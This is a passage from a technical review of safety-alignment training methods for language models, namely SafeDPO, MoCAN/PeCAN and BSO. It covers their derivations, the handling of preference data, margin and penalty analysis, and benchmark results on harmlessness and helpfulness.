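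Their formulation also allows several constraints, each with its own multiplier. Separate limits for adult content, privacy and other categories could prevent safe answers in one category from offsetting harmful answers in another. Their experiments tested only one limit, so it is unknown whether this would fix the gaps that Tran and colleagues found.

### When a rival team reran MoCAN and PeCAN

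Kim and colleagues, who proposed SafeDPO to pursue the strict constraint, retrained both methods with Huang and colleagues' public code. They kept Alpaca-7B as the starting model, chose values of λ following the original experiments and reported no modifications. The unified reward and cost models scored the results.

| Method | λ | Harmless ratio | Harmlessness score | Rescaled helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
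| PeCAN | 0.15 | 48.38% | −0.38 | 5.35 |
| PeCAN | 1.0 | 87.88% | 3.94 | 0.85 |
| PeCAN | 3.2 | 90.63% | 4.33 | 0.61 |
| MoCAN | 0.1 | 40.5% | −1.64 | 5.97 |
| MoCAN | 0.5 | 40.13% | −1.59 | 6.51 |
| MoCAN | 0.9 | 45.13% | −0.91 | 6.02 |
| MoCAN | 2.0 | 49.75% | −0.24 | 5.97 |

As expected, raising λ made PeCAN much safer but removed nearly all its gain in helpfulness. MoCAN barely responded to λ, and its harmless ratio never reached 50%. Its harmlessness score rose by 1.4 points between λ = 0.1 and λ = 2.0, compared with the 6.8 expected from the original table. The two cost models use different scales, but judging by other models that Kim and colleagues scored with both, this explains only a small part of the gap.

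MoCAN and PeCAN hardly overlap in the table, so the rerun may only appear to reverse the original ranking, in which MoCAN was slightly ahead. Where they come closest, MoCAN at λ = 2.0 is slightly safer and slightly more helpful than PeCAN at λ = 0.15. The results could therefore fit a single trade-off curve, with MoCAN near the helpful end.

Kim and colleagues had an interest in the outcome, since weak baselines make SafeDPO look better, and researchers tend to tune their own method more carefully than a competitor's. But nothing suggests that Kim and colleagues handicapped MoCAN, and it was reasonable to use the official code with the original settings. The rerun is good evidence that a competent team can follow the public instructions and still fail to get a safe model from MoCAN.

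It is much weaker evidence that the method itself cannot work. Kim and colleagues report no repeated runs for either method and do not investigate why λ had so little effect. C-DPO also relabels pairs with version 1.0 public scoring models, and it lowered the average cost by about 20 points at λ = 1, although those same models judged the result. The small effect could be due to MoCAN's random labels, which give a weaker signal than C-DPO's fixed ones, a problem in training, or a change in the code. Running MoCAN at λ = 5 or 10 and scoring it with both versions of the cost model would help separate these explanations.

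The numbers also can't be compared fairly with SafeDPO's harmless ratio of about 97%, because SafeDPO started from a model with extra fine-tuning on PKU-SafeRLHF-30K, while MoCAN and PeCAN started from Alpaca-7B without it. The released SACPO model is a more reliable basis for comparison in one respect, because its developers trained it and Kim and colleagues only had to score it.

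## SafeDPO: reordering pairs so that the safe response wins

SafeDPO returns to the strict constraint that the policy must never give an unsafe response, whereas SACPO, C-DPO and one-shot alignment all keep Safe RLHF's limit on average harm. Kim and colleagues at LG AI Research presented it in a talk at ICLR 2026. The method uses the safety labels to edit the preference data, adds one constant to the DPO loss, and trains once. It needs no cost model, no multiplier λ and no harmlessness comparisons.

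### An infinite penalty for unsafe responses

The derivation moves the constraint into the reward:

$$r_c(x,y) = \begin{cases} r(x,y) & \text{if } c(x,y) \le 0,\\ -\infty & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

A policy that gave any unsafe response positive probability would have an average reward of minus infinity, so the best policy must avoid them all. What remains is the ordinary RLHF objective with $r_c$ in place of $r$, and the first steps of the DPO derivation give its solution. Since $\exp(-\infty) = 0$, this is

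$$\pi^*(y|x) = \begin{cases} \dfrac{1}{Z_s(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,\exp\!\Big(\dfrac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big) & \text{if } y \text{ is safe},\\[2mm] 0 & \text{if } y \text{ is unsafe,}\end{cases}$$

where $Z_s(x)$ sums over safe responses only.

Kim and colleagues illustrate the intended ranking with a user who feels upset and might do something bad. One response encourages the user to act on the feeling, one only refuses, and one refuses but offers help coping. The probabilities and rewards below are invented to illustrate the formula at β = 1.

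| Response | Reference model | Reward | Best policy without the constraint | Best policy with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encourages the user to act | 50% | 2 | 81% | 0% |
| Only refuses | 30% | 0 | 7% | 36% |
| Refuses and offers help | 20% | 1 | 12% | 64% |

The constraint removes the unsafe response and rescales the probabilities of the others, so the helpful refusal is about 1.8 times as likely as the bare one in both of the last two columns. The policy therefore divides its probability according to helpfulness, but only among responses labelled safe. The method doesn't need a λ because it never trades safety against helpfulness.

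With a yes-or-no label, a slightly rude but very useful answer that an annotator marks "unsafe" ranks below every safe answer, even a useless one.

### Keep, swap or drop

Nobody can compute this ideal policy directly, but DPO needs only the preferences that a reward implies, and most of those that $r_c$ implies are easy to work out.

If both responses are safe, $r_c$ equals $r$, so the annotators' helpfulness comparison already has the right distribution. If only one response is safe, the difference in reward is infinite, and the safe response wins with probability 1 under the Bradley–Terry model. The recorded winner is therefore wrong only when an annotator found the unsafe response more helpful, and the safety labels show which pairs these are.

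This gives a simple rule for editing the data. SafeDPO keeps a pair if its winner is safe. If the winner is unsafe and the loser is safe, it swaps them. If both are unsafe, it drops the pair. Applied to the four example pairs from the *Safe RLHF* and *PKU-SafeRLHF* papers, the rule has these effects:

| Request | Winner and loser in the data | Safety | What SafeDPO trains on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injuring people with acid | Refusal with first-aid advice beats bare refusal | Both safe | The same pair |
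| Bribing an official | Advice to see a lawyer beats instructions | Safe beats unsafe | The same pair |
| Becoming a serial killer | Full answer beats refusal | Unsafe beats safe | Refusal beats full answer |
| Breaking into a government database | One set of instructions beats another | Both unsafe | Nothing |

SafeDPO differs most from the simpler baselines on the serial-killer pair. DPO-Helpful trains on the pair unchanged, and DPO-SafeBetter deletes it. SafeDPO reverses it, so the model learns to refuse a request for which annotators preferred the harmful answer.

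Swapping also treats every safety label as certain. If an annotator wrongly labels one of two safe responses "unsafe", the pair becomes mixed, and the model learns to avoid a good answer. By a rough estimate, each *BeaverTails* worker got about 90% of safety labels right. With one label per response and independent errors, about 18% of pairs with two safe responses would contain exactly one such mistake. Collecting several labels per response would reduce this share.

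### How large the penalty has to be

An infinite reward is awkward to work with, so Kim and colleagues first consider a finite penalty $C$ for each unsafe response. They prove that as $C$ grows, the best policy for this penalised objective approaches the solution of the strict problem.

The proof assumes that rewards are bounded and that, for every prompt, the reference model gives safe responses a total probability of at least some fixed $\delta > 0$. In the first version of the paper, from May 2025, Kim and colleagues instead required a single safe response with probability at least $\delta$. That is much harder to satisfy with long text. If a model gives each token of an 80-token response a probability of 90%, the whole response has a probability of only about 0.02%. The final version adds up the probabilities of all safe responses, so a hundred differently worded refusals count together.

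The required penalty follows from the odds of an unsafe response against a safe one. Under the reference model, these odds are at most $(1-\delta)/\delta$. Let $R$ be the difference between the highest and lowest possible reward. Training on the penalised reward can multiply the odds by at most $e^{(R-C)/\beta}$. To keep the total probability of unsafe responses below ε, it is therefore enough that

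$$C \;\ge\; R + \beta\log\frac{1-\delta}{\delta} + \beta\log\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}.$$

With a reward range of 10, β = 0.1, δ = 0.01 and ε = 0.001, the three terms are 10, 0.46 and 0.69, so a penalty of about 11.2 is enough. The other rows change one value at a time:

| Reward range | β | Safe probability δ | Allowed unsafe probability ε | Sufficient penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.001 | 11.2 |
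| 10 | 0.1 | 0.000001 | 0.001 | 12.1 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.000001 | 11.8 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.001 | 21.5 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.001 | 3.2 |

When β is small, the penalty only has to be slightly larger than the reward range, even if the reference model almost never responds safely. This part of the theory is sound, and the assumption about δ is mild.

However, the bound describes the best possible policy for the penalised objective, and a network trained on a fixed dataset may be far from it. For example, DPO failed to teach the small Brazilian-Portuguese model to refuse. The model's very low initial probability of refusing may have been enough to prevent any visible change, although in theory it is a minor obstacle.

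### Pairs with two unsafe responses

The next claim in the theory is that DPO on the edited data has exactly the same loss as DPO on the ideal preferences implied by $r_c$. This is correct for pairs with at least one safe response, but not when both responses are unsafe, because both rewards are then minus infinity and their difference is undefined.

The two versions of the paper treat pairs of unsafe responses differently. In the first, Kim and colleagues kept these pairs in their original order of helpfulness. Their proof cancels the two penalties and leaves the ordinary difference in reward, as happens with any finite penalty, since $(r_1 - C) - (r_2 - C) = r_1 - r_2$. The final version drops these pairs on the ground that unsafe responses have zero probability under the ideal policy, which puts the pairs outside the distribution of preference data. But the proof keeps mixed pairs, which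 also contain a response with zero probability.

Both versions are stated as exact equalities, but they use different training sets. The constraint doesn't determine which set to use, so dropping pairs of two forbidden responses is a design choice. It is sensible because the order of those responses has no effect on the ideal policy. There is also evidence that these pairs do harm. In the DPO baselines and in Xu and colleagues' comparison of DPO with PPO, leaving them out was associated with safety rates about 10 points higher.

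Nguyen and colleagues also argue for dropping pairs in which both responses are unsafe because ranking responses with almost no probability provides no useful gradient. This would be true if the policy were already safe, but the SFT model here gives unsafe responses more than half the time, and at the start of training every pair has the same gradient weight of 0.5, however unlikely its responses are. The better reason to drop these pairs is that their gradient raises the probability of one unsafe response relative to another.

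Dropping pairs in which both responses are unsafe still assumes that the rest of the data covers those responses. If the dataset compared every possible response to a prompt with every other, each unsafe response would also appear in a mixed pair, because the assumption about δ guarantees that a safe response exists. The mixed pairs would push the probability of every unsafe response towards zero, and the dropped pairs would add nothing. But a real dataset has only a few responses per prompt. If a request's only pair contains two unsafe responses, the request disappears from training entirely. The model must then learn to refuse it from other prompts, although it may be the kind of request that the model handles worst.

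Many pairs could be affected, since 44% of pairs in the first round of Safe RLHF data had two unsafe responses, although the share in PKU-SafeRLHF-30K may differ. A developer could recover some of these prompts by adding a refusal as the winner and using one of the unsafe responses as the loser.

The first and final versions of the paper report the same numbers for SafeDPO at every model size, although they describe different training sets. It is therefore unclear whether the published results come from training with or without the pairs in which both responses are unsafe. Anyone repeating the experiment should try both training sets.

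### The safety margin

Kim and colleagues worried that reordering alone might suppress unsafe responses only gradually, so they added the safety margin Δ, the same constant they tested on the DPO baselines. No pair in the edited data has an unsafe winner, so every mixed pair has the loss $-\log\sigma(u-\Delta)$ and the gradient weight $\sigma(\Delta - u)$, where $u$ is again the scaled gap.

| Scaled gap $u$ | Log-ratio difference at β = 0.1 | Weight with Δ = 0 | Weight with Δ = 10 |
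|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.99995 |
| 2 | 20 | 0.119 | 0.9997 |
| 5 | 50 | 0.007 | 0.993 |
| 10 | 100 | 0.00005 | 0.500 |

At the start of training, the margin only doubles the weight. When the gap reaches 5, the margin makes the weight about 150 times as large. Plain DPO gives such a pair very little weight, while SafeDPO still pushes the two responses apart at nearly full strength. Pairs with two safe responses have no margin, so the emphasis shifts towards safety as training continues.

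Suppose, as a simple model, that each step widens the gap of a mixed pair in proportion to its gradient weight. Reaching a gap of 5 then takes about 30 times as many steps without the margin as with Δ = 10. By the time a pair trained with the margin reaches 5, the same pair under plain DPO reaches only about 1.5. These numbers are only illustrative, because real updates affect many pairs at once.

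### Why the margin leaves the ideal policy unchanged

Kim and colleagues prove that Δ does not change the set of optimal policies. Their proof in the first version amounts to the statement that infinity plus Δ is still infinity. The result is easier to understand from the shape of the loss.

On a mixed pair, $-\log\sigma(u-\Delta)$ falls towards zero as the gap $u$ grows. For any Δ, only an infinite gap minimises it, which means giving the unsafe response zero probability. If both responses are safe and annotators would prefer one of them 80% of the time, the average loss over many such judgements is lowest at $u = \log 4 \approx 1.4$, regardless of Δ. The ideal policy therefore minimises both kinds of loss at once for every Δ.

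By the same argument, β does not affect where the minimum lies for a mixed pair. *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (2024) notes that if the data records only one outcome for a pair, the Bradley–Terry model requires an infinite difference in reward, and the policy overfits however strong the KL regularisation is. This is usually a flaw in DPO, but for a mixed pair the strict constraint requires an infinite gap.

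Azar and colleagues designed identity policy optimisation (IPO) to avoid such overfitting. Its squared loss discourages the policy's log-probability ratios from moving too far from the reference model's (*Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation*, 2024). Kim and colleagues suggest applying their data rule and margin to other losses, including IPO, and state that the resulting methods keep the same guarantees.

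This cannot be right for IPO. In the paper's notation, the IPO loss for a mixed pair would be $(u - \Delta - 1)^2$, which has its minimum at $u = 1 + \Delta$. The optimum would therefore depend on Δ, and the unsafe response would keep some probability. At β = 0.1, for example, the best difference between the two log-ratios would be 10 without a margin and 110 with Δ = 10. The guarantee for SafeDPO relies on a loss that has no minimum at any finite $u$ on mixed pairs.

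Even for SafeDPO, we can infer little about a trained model from this result, because the optimum lies at infinity and training always stops short of it, here after three epochs. The margin greatly affects how far the model moves towards the optimum by then. For example, it made DPO-Harmless 17 points safer, although the same argument about mixed pairs applies there.

SafeDPO is limited by its data as well as by the three epochs of training. Even infinite training would make only the unsafe responses in the data less likely, and other unsafe text could become more likely, like response C in the example by Xu and colleagues. The theory shows that SafeDPO's objective targets the right policy, but experiments are needed to measure how close the trained model comes to it.

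### Results with the unified scoring models

In the main experiment, Kim and colleagues trained SafeDPO with Δ = 10 on PKU-SafeRLHF-30K, starting from the same SFT model as the DPO baselines. The unified cost model classified 97.24% of its responses as safe, and its rescaled helpfulness, measured with the unified reward model, was 4.86. Elsewhere the paper lists 96.87% and 4.61 for the same method. With about 800 test prompts, the two percentages correspond to roughly 22 and 25 unsafe responses, a negligible difference.

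In the evaluation where SafeDPO gave 25 unsafe responses, the SFT model gave unsafe responses to 435 of the 798 prompts. SafeDPO responded safely to 411 of those 435. It gave an unsafe response to only one prompt that the SFT model had answered safely.

In some of the outputs, SafeDPO also offered a harmless alternative instead of complying. When asked for the best scams, DPO-Helpful listed eight, while SafeDPO suggested starting a business, freelancing or selling things online. When someone wanted to hack a smart toaster to burn another person's food, SafeDPO advised against it and recommended recipes that need no electrical appliances.

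SafeDPO's helpfulness score of 4.86 means it achieved about half of DPO-Helpful's gain over the SFT model. Some of the gap is unavoidable, because DPO-Helpful got its score of 10 partly by answering dangerous questions in full, which a safe model can't do. The highest score a safe model could get is unknown, but it is probably well below 10.

The DPO baselines with the same margin make it possible to estimate which part of SafeDPO does the work:

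| Method, all with Δ = 10 | Mixed pairs with an unsafe winner | Pairs with two unsafe responses | Harmless ratio | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO-Helpful | Kept, with almost no initial weight | Kept, more helpful response wins | 51.63% | 9.18 |
| DPO-SafeBetter | Deleted | Deleted | 62.13% | 8.82 |
| DPO-Harmless | Safer response wins | Kept, safer response wins | 93.88% | 3.43 |
| SafeDPO | Swapped | Dropped in the final version | 97.24% | 4.86 |

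If SafeDPO dropped the pairs with two unsafe responses, its training data differed from DPO-SafeBetter's only by the swapped pairs. In that case, swapping raised the harmless ratio by 35 points and lowered helpfulness by about 4 points. If it kept those pairs, as the first version of the paper describes, the closest comparison is DPO-Helpful, and swapping raised the harmless ratio by 46 points. Either way, most of the gain comes from swapping pairs, and filtering them out instead is much less effective.

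SafeDPO's lead over DPO-Harmless is much smaller, at 3 points of safety and 1.4 points of helpfulness. Both methods make the safe response win every mixed pair. SafeDPO's main advantage is that it ranks two safe responses by helpfulness, so it doesn't teach the model to prefer the more cautious one. It also doesn't require the harmlessness comparisons that DPO-Harmless needs.

On XSTest, SafeDPO refused more harmless prompts than any of the baselines. Kim and colleagues acknowledge in their presentation that strict safety comes "at the cost of conservativeness".

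### How much the size of the margin matters

Kim and colleagues also trained SafeDPO with margins Δ of 0, 2, 5, 10 and 20. The harmless ratio stayed high at every margin. Even with Δ = 0, it was comparable to that of Safe RLHF, which reached 88.97% in the main evaluation. Reordering therefore accounts for most of the gain in harmlessness, and the margin seems to add the last several percentage points.

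The SafeDPO paper interprets the small effect of the margin Δ as consistent with the theory that Δ doesn't change the optimum. A simpler explanation is that a model with a high harmless ratio has little room to improve. The margin had a much larger effect on the baselines, which started from lower ratios.

Helpfulness fell at Δ = 50. With a margin this large, the weight of every mixed pair stays close to 1 for nearly all of training, which effectively switches off DPO's weighting of pairs. Kim and colleagues suspect that this causes the same degeneration that Rafailov and colleagues saw without the weighting, and they recommend a margin between 0 and 10. Nguyen and colleagues, who reinterpret the margin as a finite safety penalty, also found worse results with a related loss at values of 40 and above.

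It is less obvious why a margin of 50 should be worse than 20. When a pair's gap is below about 15, both margins give it a weight above 0.99, so the gradients are almost identical. Any real difference must come from pairs with larger gaps, which at β = 0.1 means log-ratios more than 150 apart, an extreme change from the reference model. Measuring the gaps during training would show whether this happens. It would also be a better guide to choosing Δ than a fixed range, since the effect of a margin also depends on β and the length of training.

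### Models from 1.5 to 13 billion parameters

Kim and colleagues repeated the training with five models and the same hyperparameters to test whether the results depend on the starting model. They fine-tuned each model on instruction-following examples, unless it already had this training, and then on PKU-SafeRLHF-30K.

| Base model | Harmless ratio | Harmlessness score | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
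| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 96.38% | 6.30 | 4.40 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 95.50% | 6.07 | 4.43 |
| Llama-2-7B (main experiment) | 97.24% | 5.92 | 4.86 |
| Llama-3-8B | 97.88% | 6.44 | 4.29 |
| Llama-2-13B | 97.00% | 5.57 | 7.60 |

The harmless ratio ranges from 95.50% to 97.88%, a gap of about 19 responses out of 800, and shows no clear trend with model size. The same settings worked for three model families without retuning, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to use the method.

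The table has no SFT or DPO baselines for the other four sizes, so it can't show how much SafeDPO improved those models. The 13B model's helpfulness score of 7.60 is also hard to interpret, because the scale depends on two anchor models and the paper does not specify whether every size used the 7B anchors. If they all did, a larger model could score higher simply because it writes better answers.

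### Components and computing cost

SafeDPO's savings over Safe RLHF are easier to establish than its lead in safety. To train the policy, Safe RLHF needs six networks and SafeDPO, like plain DPO, needs two. Kim and colleagues timed both on a machine with 16 A100 GPUs:

| Stage | Safe RLHF | SafeDPO |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model training | 1,121 seconds | – |
| Cost model training | 1,122 seconds | – |
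| Policy training | 32,957 seconds | 1,388 seconds |
| Total | 9.8 hours | 23 minutes |

SafeDPO was about 25 times as fast as Safe RLHF. Most of Safe RLHF's time goes on policy training, because PPO needs fresh responses throughout, and training the two scoring models takes only 6%. These times exclude the initial SFT stage, which both methods share, and any hyperparameter search. Including the search would probably widen the gap, because Safe RLHF has hyperparameters for its scoring models, PPO and the multiplier, while SafeDPO adds only Δ to those of DPO.

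SafeDPO also needs fewer human judgements than Safe RLHF. Both use helpfulness comparisons and safety labels, but Safe RLHF also requires harmlessness comparisons, on which the *BeaverTails* workers agreed least often.

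## BSO: a family of losses that contains SafeDPO

SafeDPO takes its logistic loss from DPO and adds a margin to it. In *BSO*, from May 2026, Nguyen and colleagues derive the same loss from a penalty on unsafe responses and show that it belongs to a large family of losses with the same ideal policy. Their method, Bregman Safety Optimization (BSO), uses the same data as SafeDPO and needs no scoring models. They count one new hyperparameter, the penalty $C$, but the version they test has a second, λ.

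### The ideal policy as a product of three factors

BSO starts from the finite penalty $C$ in SafeDPO's theory. With $s$ equal to 1 for an unsafe response and 0 for a safe one, the best policy is

$$\pi^*(y|x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y) - C\,s(y)}{\beta}\Big).$$

Dividing the winner's probability by the loser's cancels $Z(x)$. The difference in reward remains, and the Bradley–Terry model turns it into odds. If $p$ is the probability that an annotator finds the winner more helpful, then $e^{r_w - r_l} = p/(1-p)$, and

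$$\frac{\pi^*(y_w|x)}{\pi^*(y_l|x)} = \underbrace{\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l|x)}}_{\text{reference ratio}} \times \underbrace{\Big(\frac{p}{1-p}\Big)^{1/\beta}}_{\text{helpfulness odds}} \times \underbrace{e^{-C(s_w - s_l)/\beta}}_{\text{safety correction}}.$$

Suppose the reference model gives a harmful answer and a refusal equally often, and annotators prefer the harmful answer 80% of the time. With β = 1 and $C$ = 5, the three factors are 1, 4 and 0.0067. Their product is 0.027, so the ideal policy gives the harmful answer about once for every 37 refusals. When two responses have the same safety label, the correction equals 1 and the formula reduces to the one behind plain DPO.

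### Matching the ratios

Knowing this ratio for every pair of responses is enough to determine the whole policy, because the probabilities must add up to one. BSO therefore trains the policy to match ratios. Let $u$ be the scaled gap from the DPO loss, and rearrange the formula to isolate the odds that the recorded loser would have won:

$$R_{\text{data}} = \frac{1-p}{p}, \qquad R_\theta = e^{-z}, \qquad z = u + C(s_w - s_l).$$

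When $R_\theta$ equals $R_{\text{data}}$ for every pair, the policy is the ideal one. Matching the two ratios is a density ratio estimation problem. *Preference Optimization by Estimating the Ratio of the Data Distribution* (Kim, Bae and colleagues, 2025) applied this approach to ordinary DPO, and Nguyen and colleagues added the safety correction.

To measure the mismatch between two ratios, both teams use a Bregman divergence. Take a strictly convex function $f$ and draw its tangent at $R_\theta$. The divergence is the height of the curve above that tangent at $R_{\text{data}}$:

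$$f(R_{\text{data}}) - f(R_\theta) - f'(R_\theta)\,(R_{\text{data}} - R_\theta).$$

A strictly convex curve touches each of its tangents at only one point, so the divergence is zero only when the two ratios agree. For $f(R) = (R-1)^2$, the divergence is the squared error, $(R_{\text{data}} - R_\theta)^2$.

Nobody knows $R_{\text{data}}$ for a given pair, since the dataset records who won and not how likely that was. But multiplying by $(1-p)/p$ converts an average over recorded outcomes into an average over reversed ones, and reversing a pair turns $R_\theta$ into $1/R_\theta$. Apart from a constant, the average divergence therefore equals the average of

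$$\mathcal{L}_f = f'(R_\theta)\,R_\theta - f(R_\theta) - f'(1/R_\theta),$$

which requires only the two networks' log-probabilities and the safety labels. Each choice of $f$, known as the generator, gives a different loss:

| Generator | $f(R)$ | Loss, without constants |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic | $\tfrac12\big[R\log R - (1+R)\log(1+R)\big]$ | $\log(1+R)$ |
| KLIEP | $R\log R - R$ | $R + \log R$ |
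| LSIF | $(R-1)^2$ | $R^2 - 2/R$ |
| Scaled Basu | $\dfrac{R^{1+\lambda} - R}{4\lambda(1+\lambda)}$ | $\dfrac{R^{1+\lambda}}{4(1+\lambda)} - \dfrac{R^{-\lambda}}{4\lambda}$ |

KLIEP (the Kullback–Leibler importance estimation procedure) and LSIF (least-squares importance fitting) are older methods for estimating density ratios. Kim, Bae and colleagues designed the scaled Basu generator, whose factor of 4 gives it the same gradient weight as DPO at the start of training.

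SafeDPO is the logistic case. Substituting $R = e^{-z}$ gives

$$\log(1 + e^{-z}) = -\log\sigma(z) = -\log\sigma\big(u - (s_l - s_w)\,C\big),$$

which is SafeDPO's loss with the penalty $C$ in place of the margin Δ.

### How each loss weights a pair

The gradient for a single pair points in the same direction under every generator, towards the winner and away from the loser. Only its weight $W$ changes:

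$$W_{\text{logistic}} = \frac{R}{1+R}, \quad W_{\text{KLIEP}} = R + 1, \quad W_{\text{LSIF}} = 2R^2 + \frac{2}{R}, \quad W_{\text{Basu}} = \frac{R^{1+\lambda} + R^{-\lambda}}{4}.$$

A pair with two safe responses starts training at $R = 1$, while a pair with a safe winner and an unsafe loser starts at $R = e^C$. The values below follow from the formulas, with λ = 0.2 for the scaled Basu loss.

| Pair | $R$ | Logistic | KLIEP | LSIF | Scaled Basu |
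|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, at the start | 1 | 0.50 | 2 | 4 | 0.50 |
| Ordinary, gap of 5 | 0.0067 | 0.0067 | 1.01 | 297 | 0.68 |
| Ordinary, gap of 10 | 0.000045 | 0.000045 | 1.00 | 44,053 | 1.85 |
| Mixed, at the start, $C$ = 5 | 148 | 0.99 | 149 | 44,053 | 101 |
| Mixed, at the start, $C$ = 30 | 1.1 × 10¹³ | 1.00 | 1.1 × 10¹³ | 2.3 × 10²⁶ | 1.1 × 10¹⁵ |

Nguyen and colleagues want a generator that gives ordinary pairs about the same weight as DPO and gives mixed pairs much more. The logistic weight cannot exceed 1, which is too little for mixed pairs. LSIF gives ordinary pairs eight times DPO's weight from the start. The scaled Basu generator meets both requirements, and they use it in their experiments.

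Their analysis covers $R$ near 1 and very large $R$, but training pushes $R$ towards zero, where the generators differ just as much. Once the policy ranks a pair correctly by a wide margin, the logistic loss gives it almost no weight, while the KLIEP weight levels off at 1. Under LSIF and the scaled Basu loss with positive λ, the weight grows again, so the better the policy separates two responses, the harder training pushes them apart. Unlike the logistic loss, which can't fall below zero, the other three losses can fall without limit.

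Kim, Bae and colleagues treat this as an advantage, since λ lets the experimenter choose how much to emphasise pairs that the policy already ranks confidently. To test the losses on general dialogue, they trained Pythia-2.8B, a small open model, on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, and GPT-4 compared its answers with the preferred responses in the dataset. The scaled Basu version won 57.0% of these comparisons, against 48.5% for DPO, 48.5% for KLIEP and 50.5% for LSIF. It also produced more varied text than DPO. GPT-4 judged overall quality, so the win rates don't show how often each model gave a harmful answer.

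### The theorem assumes different data from the algorithm

Nguyen and colleagues prove that minimising any of these losses yields the ideal policy for penalty $C$ if the model is flexible enough. The proof also assumes that the data cover every pair of responses, with wins and losses at the rates the Bradley–Terry model predicts.

The weights explain why the result holds for every generator. Reversing a pair multiplies its weight by $e^z$. If annotators choose one response with probability $p$ and the other with probability $1-p$, the two opposing pushes balance when

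$$p\,W = (1-p)\,e^z\,W, \qquad\text{so}\qquad e^z = \frac{p}{1-p}.$$

The weight $W$ cancels, so the balance point does not depend on the choice of $f$. For a mixed pair whose harmful response is preferred 80% of the time, with $C = 30$, the pushes balance when the scaled gap in favour of the safe response is $30 - \log 4 \approx 28.6$. A larger penalty $C$ increases this gap.

Nguyen and colleagues found the full objective numerically unstable for large $C$, so their algorithm first swaps and drops pairs by SafeDPO's rule, then trains on the changed data with what they call a moderate $C$ in the loss. The theorem doesn't apply to this training under either the logistic or the scaled Basu loss. After the swap, nothing in the loss limits the gap on a mixed pair, so the best gap under the logistic loss is infinite for any $C$, as it was for any Δ in SafeDPO. The scaled Basu loss has no minimum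 at all, and its push to widen the gap grows stronger as the gap widens.

The swap also counts the penalty twice. If the labels were sampled from a Bradley–Terry model of the penalised reward, ordinary DPO on those labels would already train towards the right gap, without $C$ in the loss. Swapping is the extreme version of such relabelling, and BSO also adds $C$ to the loss.

This also resolves an apparent conflict over the margin. Nguyen and colleagues call SafeDPO's margin a heuristic and present their derivation as its proper justification. In the SafeDPO paper, Kim and colleagues add the margin by choice and prove that it leaves the optimum unchanged. Each account is correct under its own assumptions about the data. $C$ determines the optimum on the original comparisons, but on swapped data with the logistic loss it affects only the path towards an optimum at infinity. Since both methods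 train on swapped data, the SafeDPO paper's account is the one that applies to SafeDPO in practice.

One SafeDPO baseline, DPO-Helpful with a margin of 10, comes close to testing the theorem's version. It uses the original comparisons and exactly the loss that the BSO derivation gives for the logistic generator with $C$ = 10. Its harmless ratio was little more than half of SafeDPO's. The theory assumes that each pair has many judgements, so that the safe response wins at least sometimes. In a real dataset, most pairs have one recorded outcome. If the harmful response won, the model has no opposing judgement from which to learn to prefer the safe one. Swapping supplies that preference, so it is far more than a numerical convenience.

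### Results on two small models

Nguyen and colleagues trained the instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-0.5B and Llama-3.2-3B on PKU-SafeRLHF-30K. They used the public checkpoints as reference models, without the fine-tuning on this dataset that SafeDPO's experiments included. They measured mean reward and harmless ratio with the unified reward and cost models. The baselines were SFT, Safe RLHF, SACPO and SafeDPO.

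BSO had the best combination of the two scores on both models. Its lead was narrower on Llama than on Qwen, which Nguyen and colleagues attribute to Llama's better starting point. The paper and its appendices plot the scores but don't tabulate them, so readers can only estimate the size of the lead. For Qwen, Nguyen and colleagues describe the best BSO setting as only slightly better than SafeDPO on harmlessness.

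For the Llama models, they also used DeepSeek-V4, a language model, as a judge. It rated each answer's helpfulness from 1 to 10 and separately classified the answer as safe or unsafe, using a list of 13 kinds of harm. BSO came first on both measures. SafeDPO was relatively strong on safety but less helpful, and SFT was fairly helpful but the least safe. Agreement from a judge outside the Beaver family makes it less likely that BSO merely exploits a quirk of the unified models. However, they sampled the judge's verdicts at a temperature of 0.7, which adds some randomness, and they report no repeated training runs.

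SafeDPO is the most informative baseline because it applies the same rule to the data as BSO, so a difference in their results should come from the loss. But the paper lists hyperparameters only for BSO. If the SafeDPO baseline kept its usual margin of 10 while BSO used a tuned $C$ of 30, the comparison mixes the effect of the generator with that of the constant. Running SafeDPO's loss through the same sweep of $C$ would separate the two effects and take little compute, since each Qwen run took about 20 minutes on one H200 GPU and each Llama run about 45.

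### The sweeps of C and λ

Both sweeps used the Qwen model. The main settings were three epochs, batches of 16 pairs, a learning rate of 1e-6, the RMSprop optimiser and gradient clipping at a norm of 10. The list of settings omits β.

With λ fixed at 0.2, the researchers tried eight values of the penalty $C$ between 5 and 50. Small penalties kept the model helpful but made it only slightly safer, $C = 30$ gave the best balance, and results worsened at 40 and above. With $C$ fixed at 30, they tried six values of λ from 0 to 1. Results were best at 0.2 and declined gradually at 0.3 and 0.5. Both helpfulness and safety collapsed at 0.6 and 1.0.

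That makes 13 different settings, and the best one supplied the main Qwen result. Nguyen and colleagues scored the sweeps with the same models as the main comparison and mention no separate validation prompts, so choosing the best setting probably overstates BSO's performance somewhat.

They attribute both declines to too much emphasis on mixed pairs, which they say overwhelms the helpfulness signal. The starting weights, calculated here from the scaled Basu formula, make this explanation hard to accept.

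| $C$ | λ | Starting weight of a mixed pair | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.2 | 1.0 × 10² | Little gain in safety |
| 30 | 0.2 | 1.1 × 10¹⁵ | Best |
| 30 | 0.5 | 8.7 × 10¹⁸ | Usable, but declining |
| 30 | 0.6 | 1.8 × 10²⁰ | Collapse |
| 40 | 0.2 | 1.8 × 10²⁰ | Worse |

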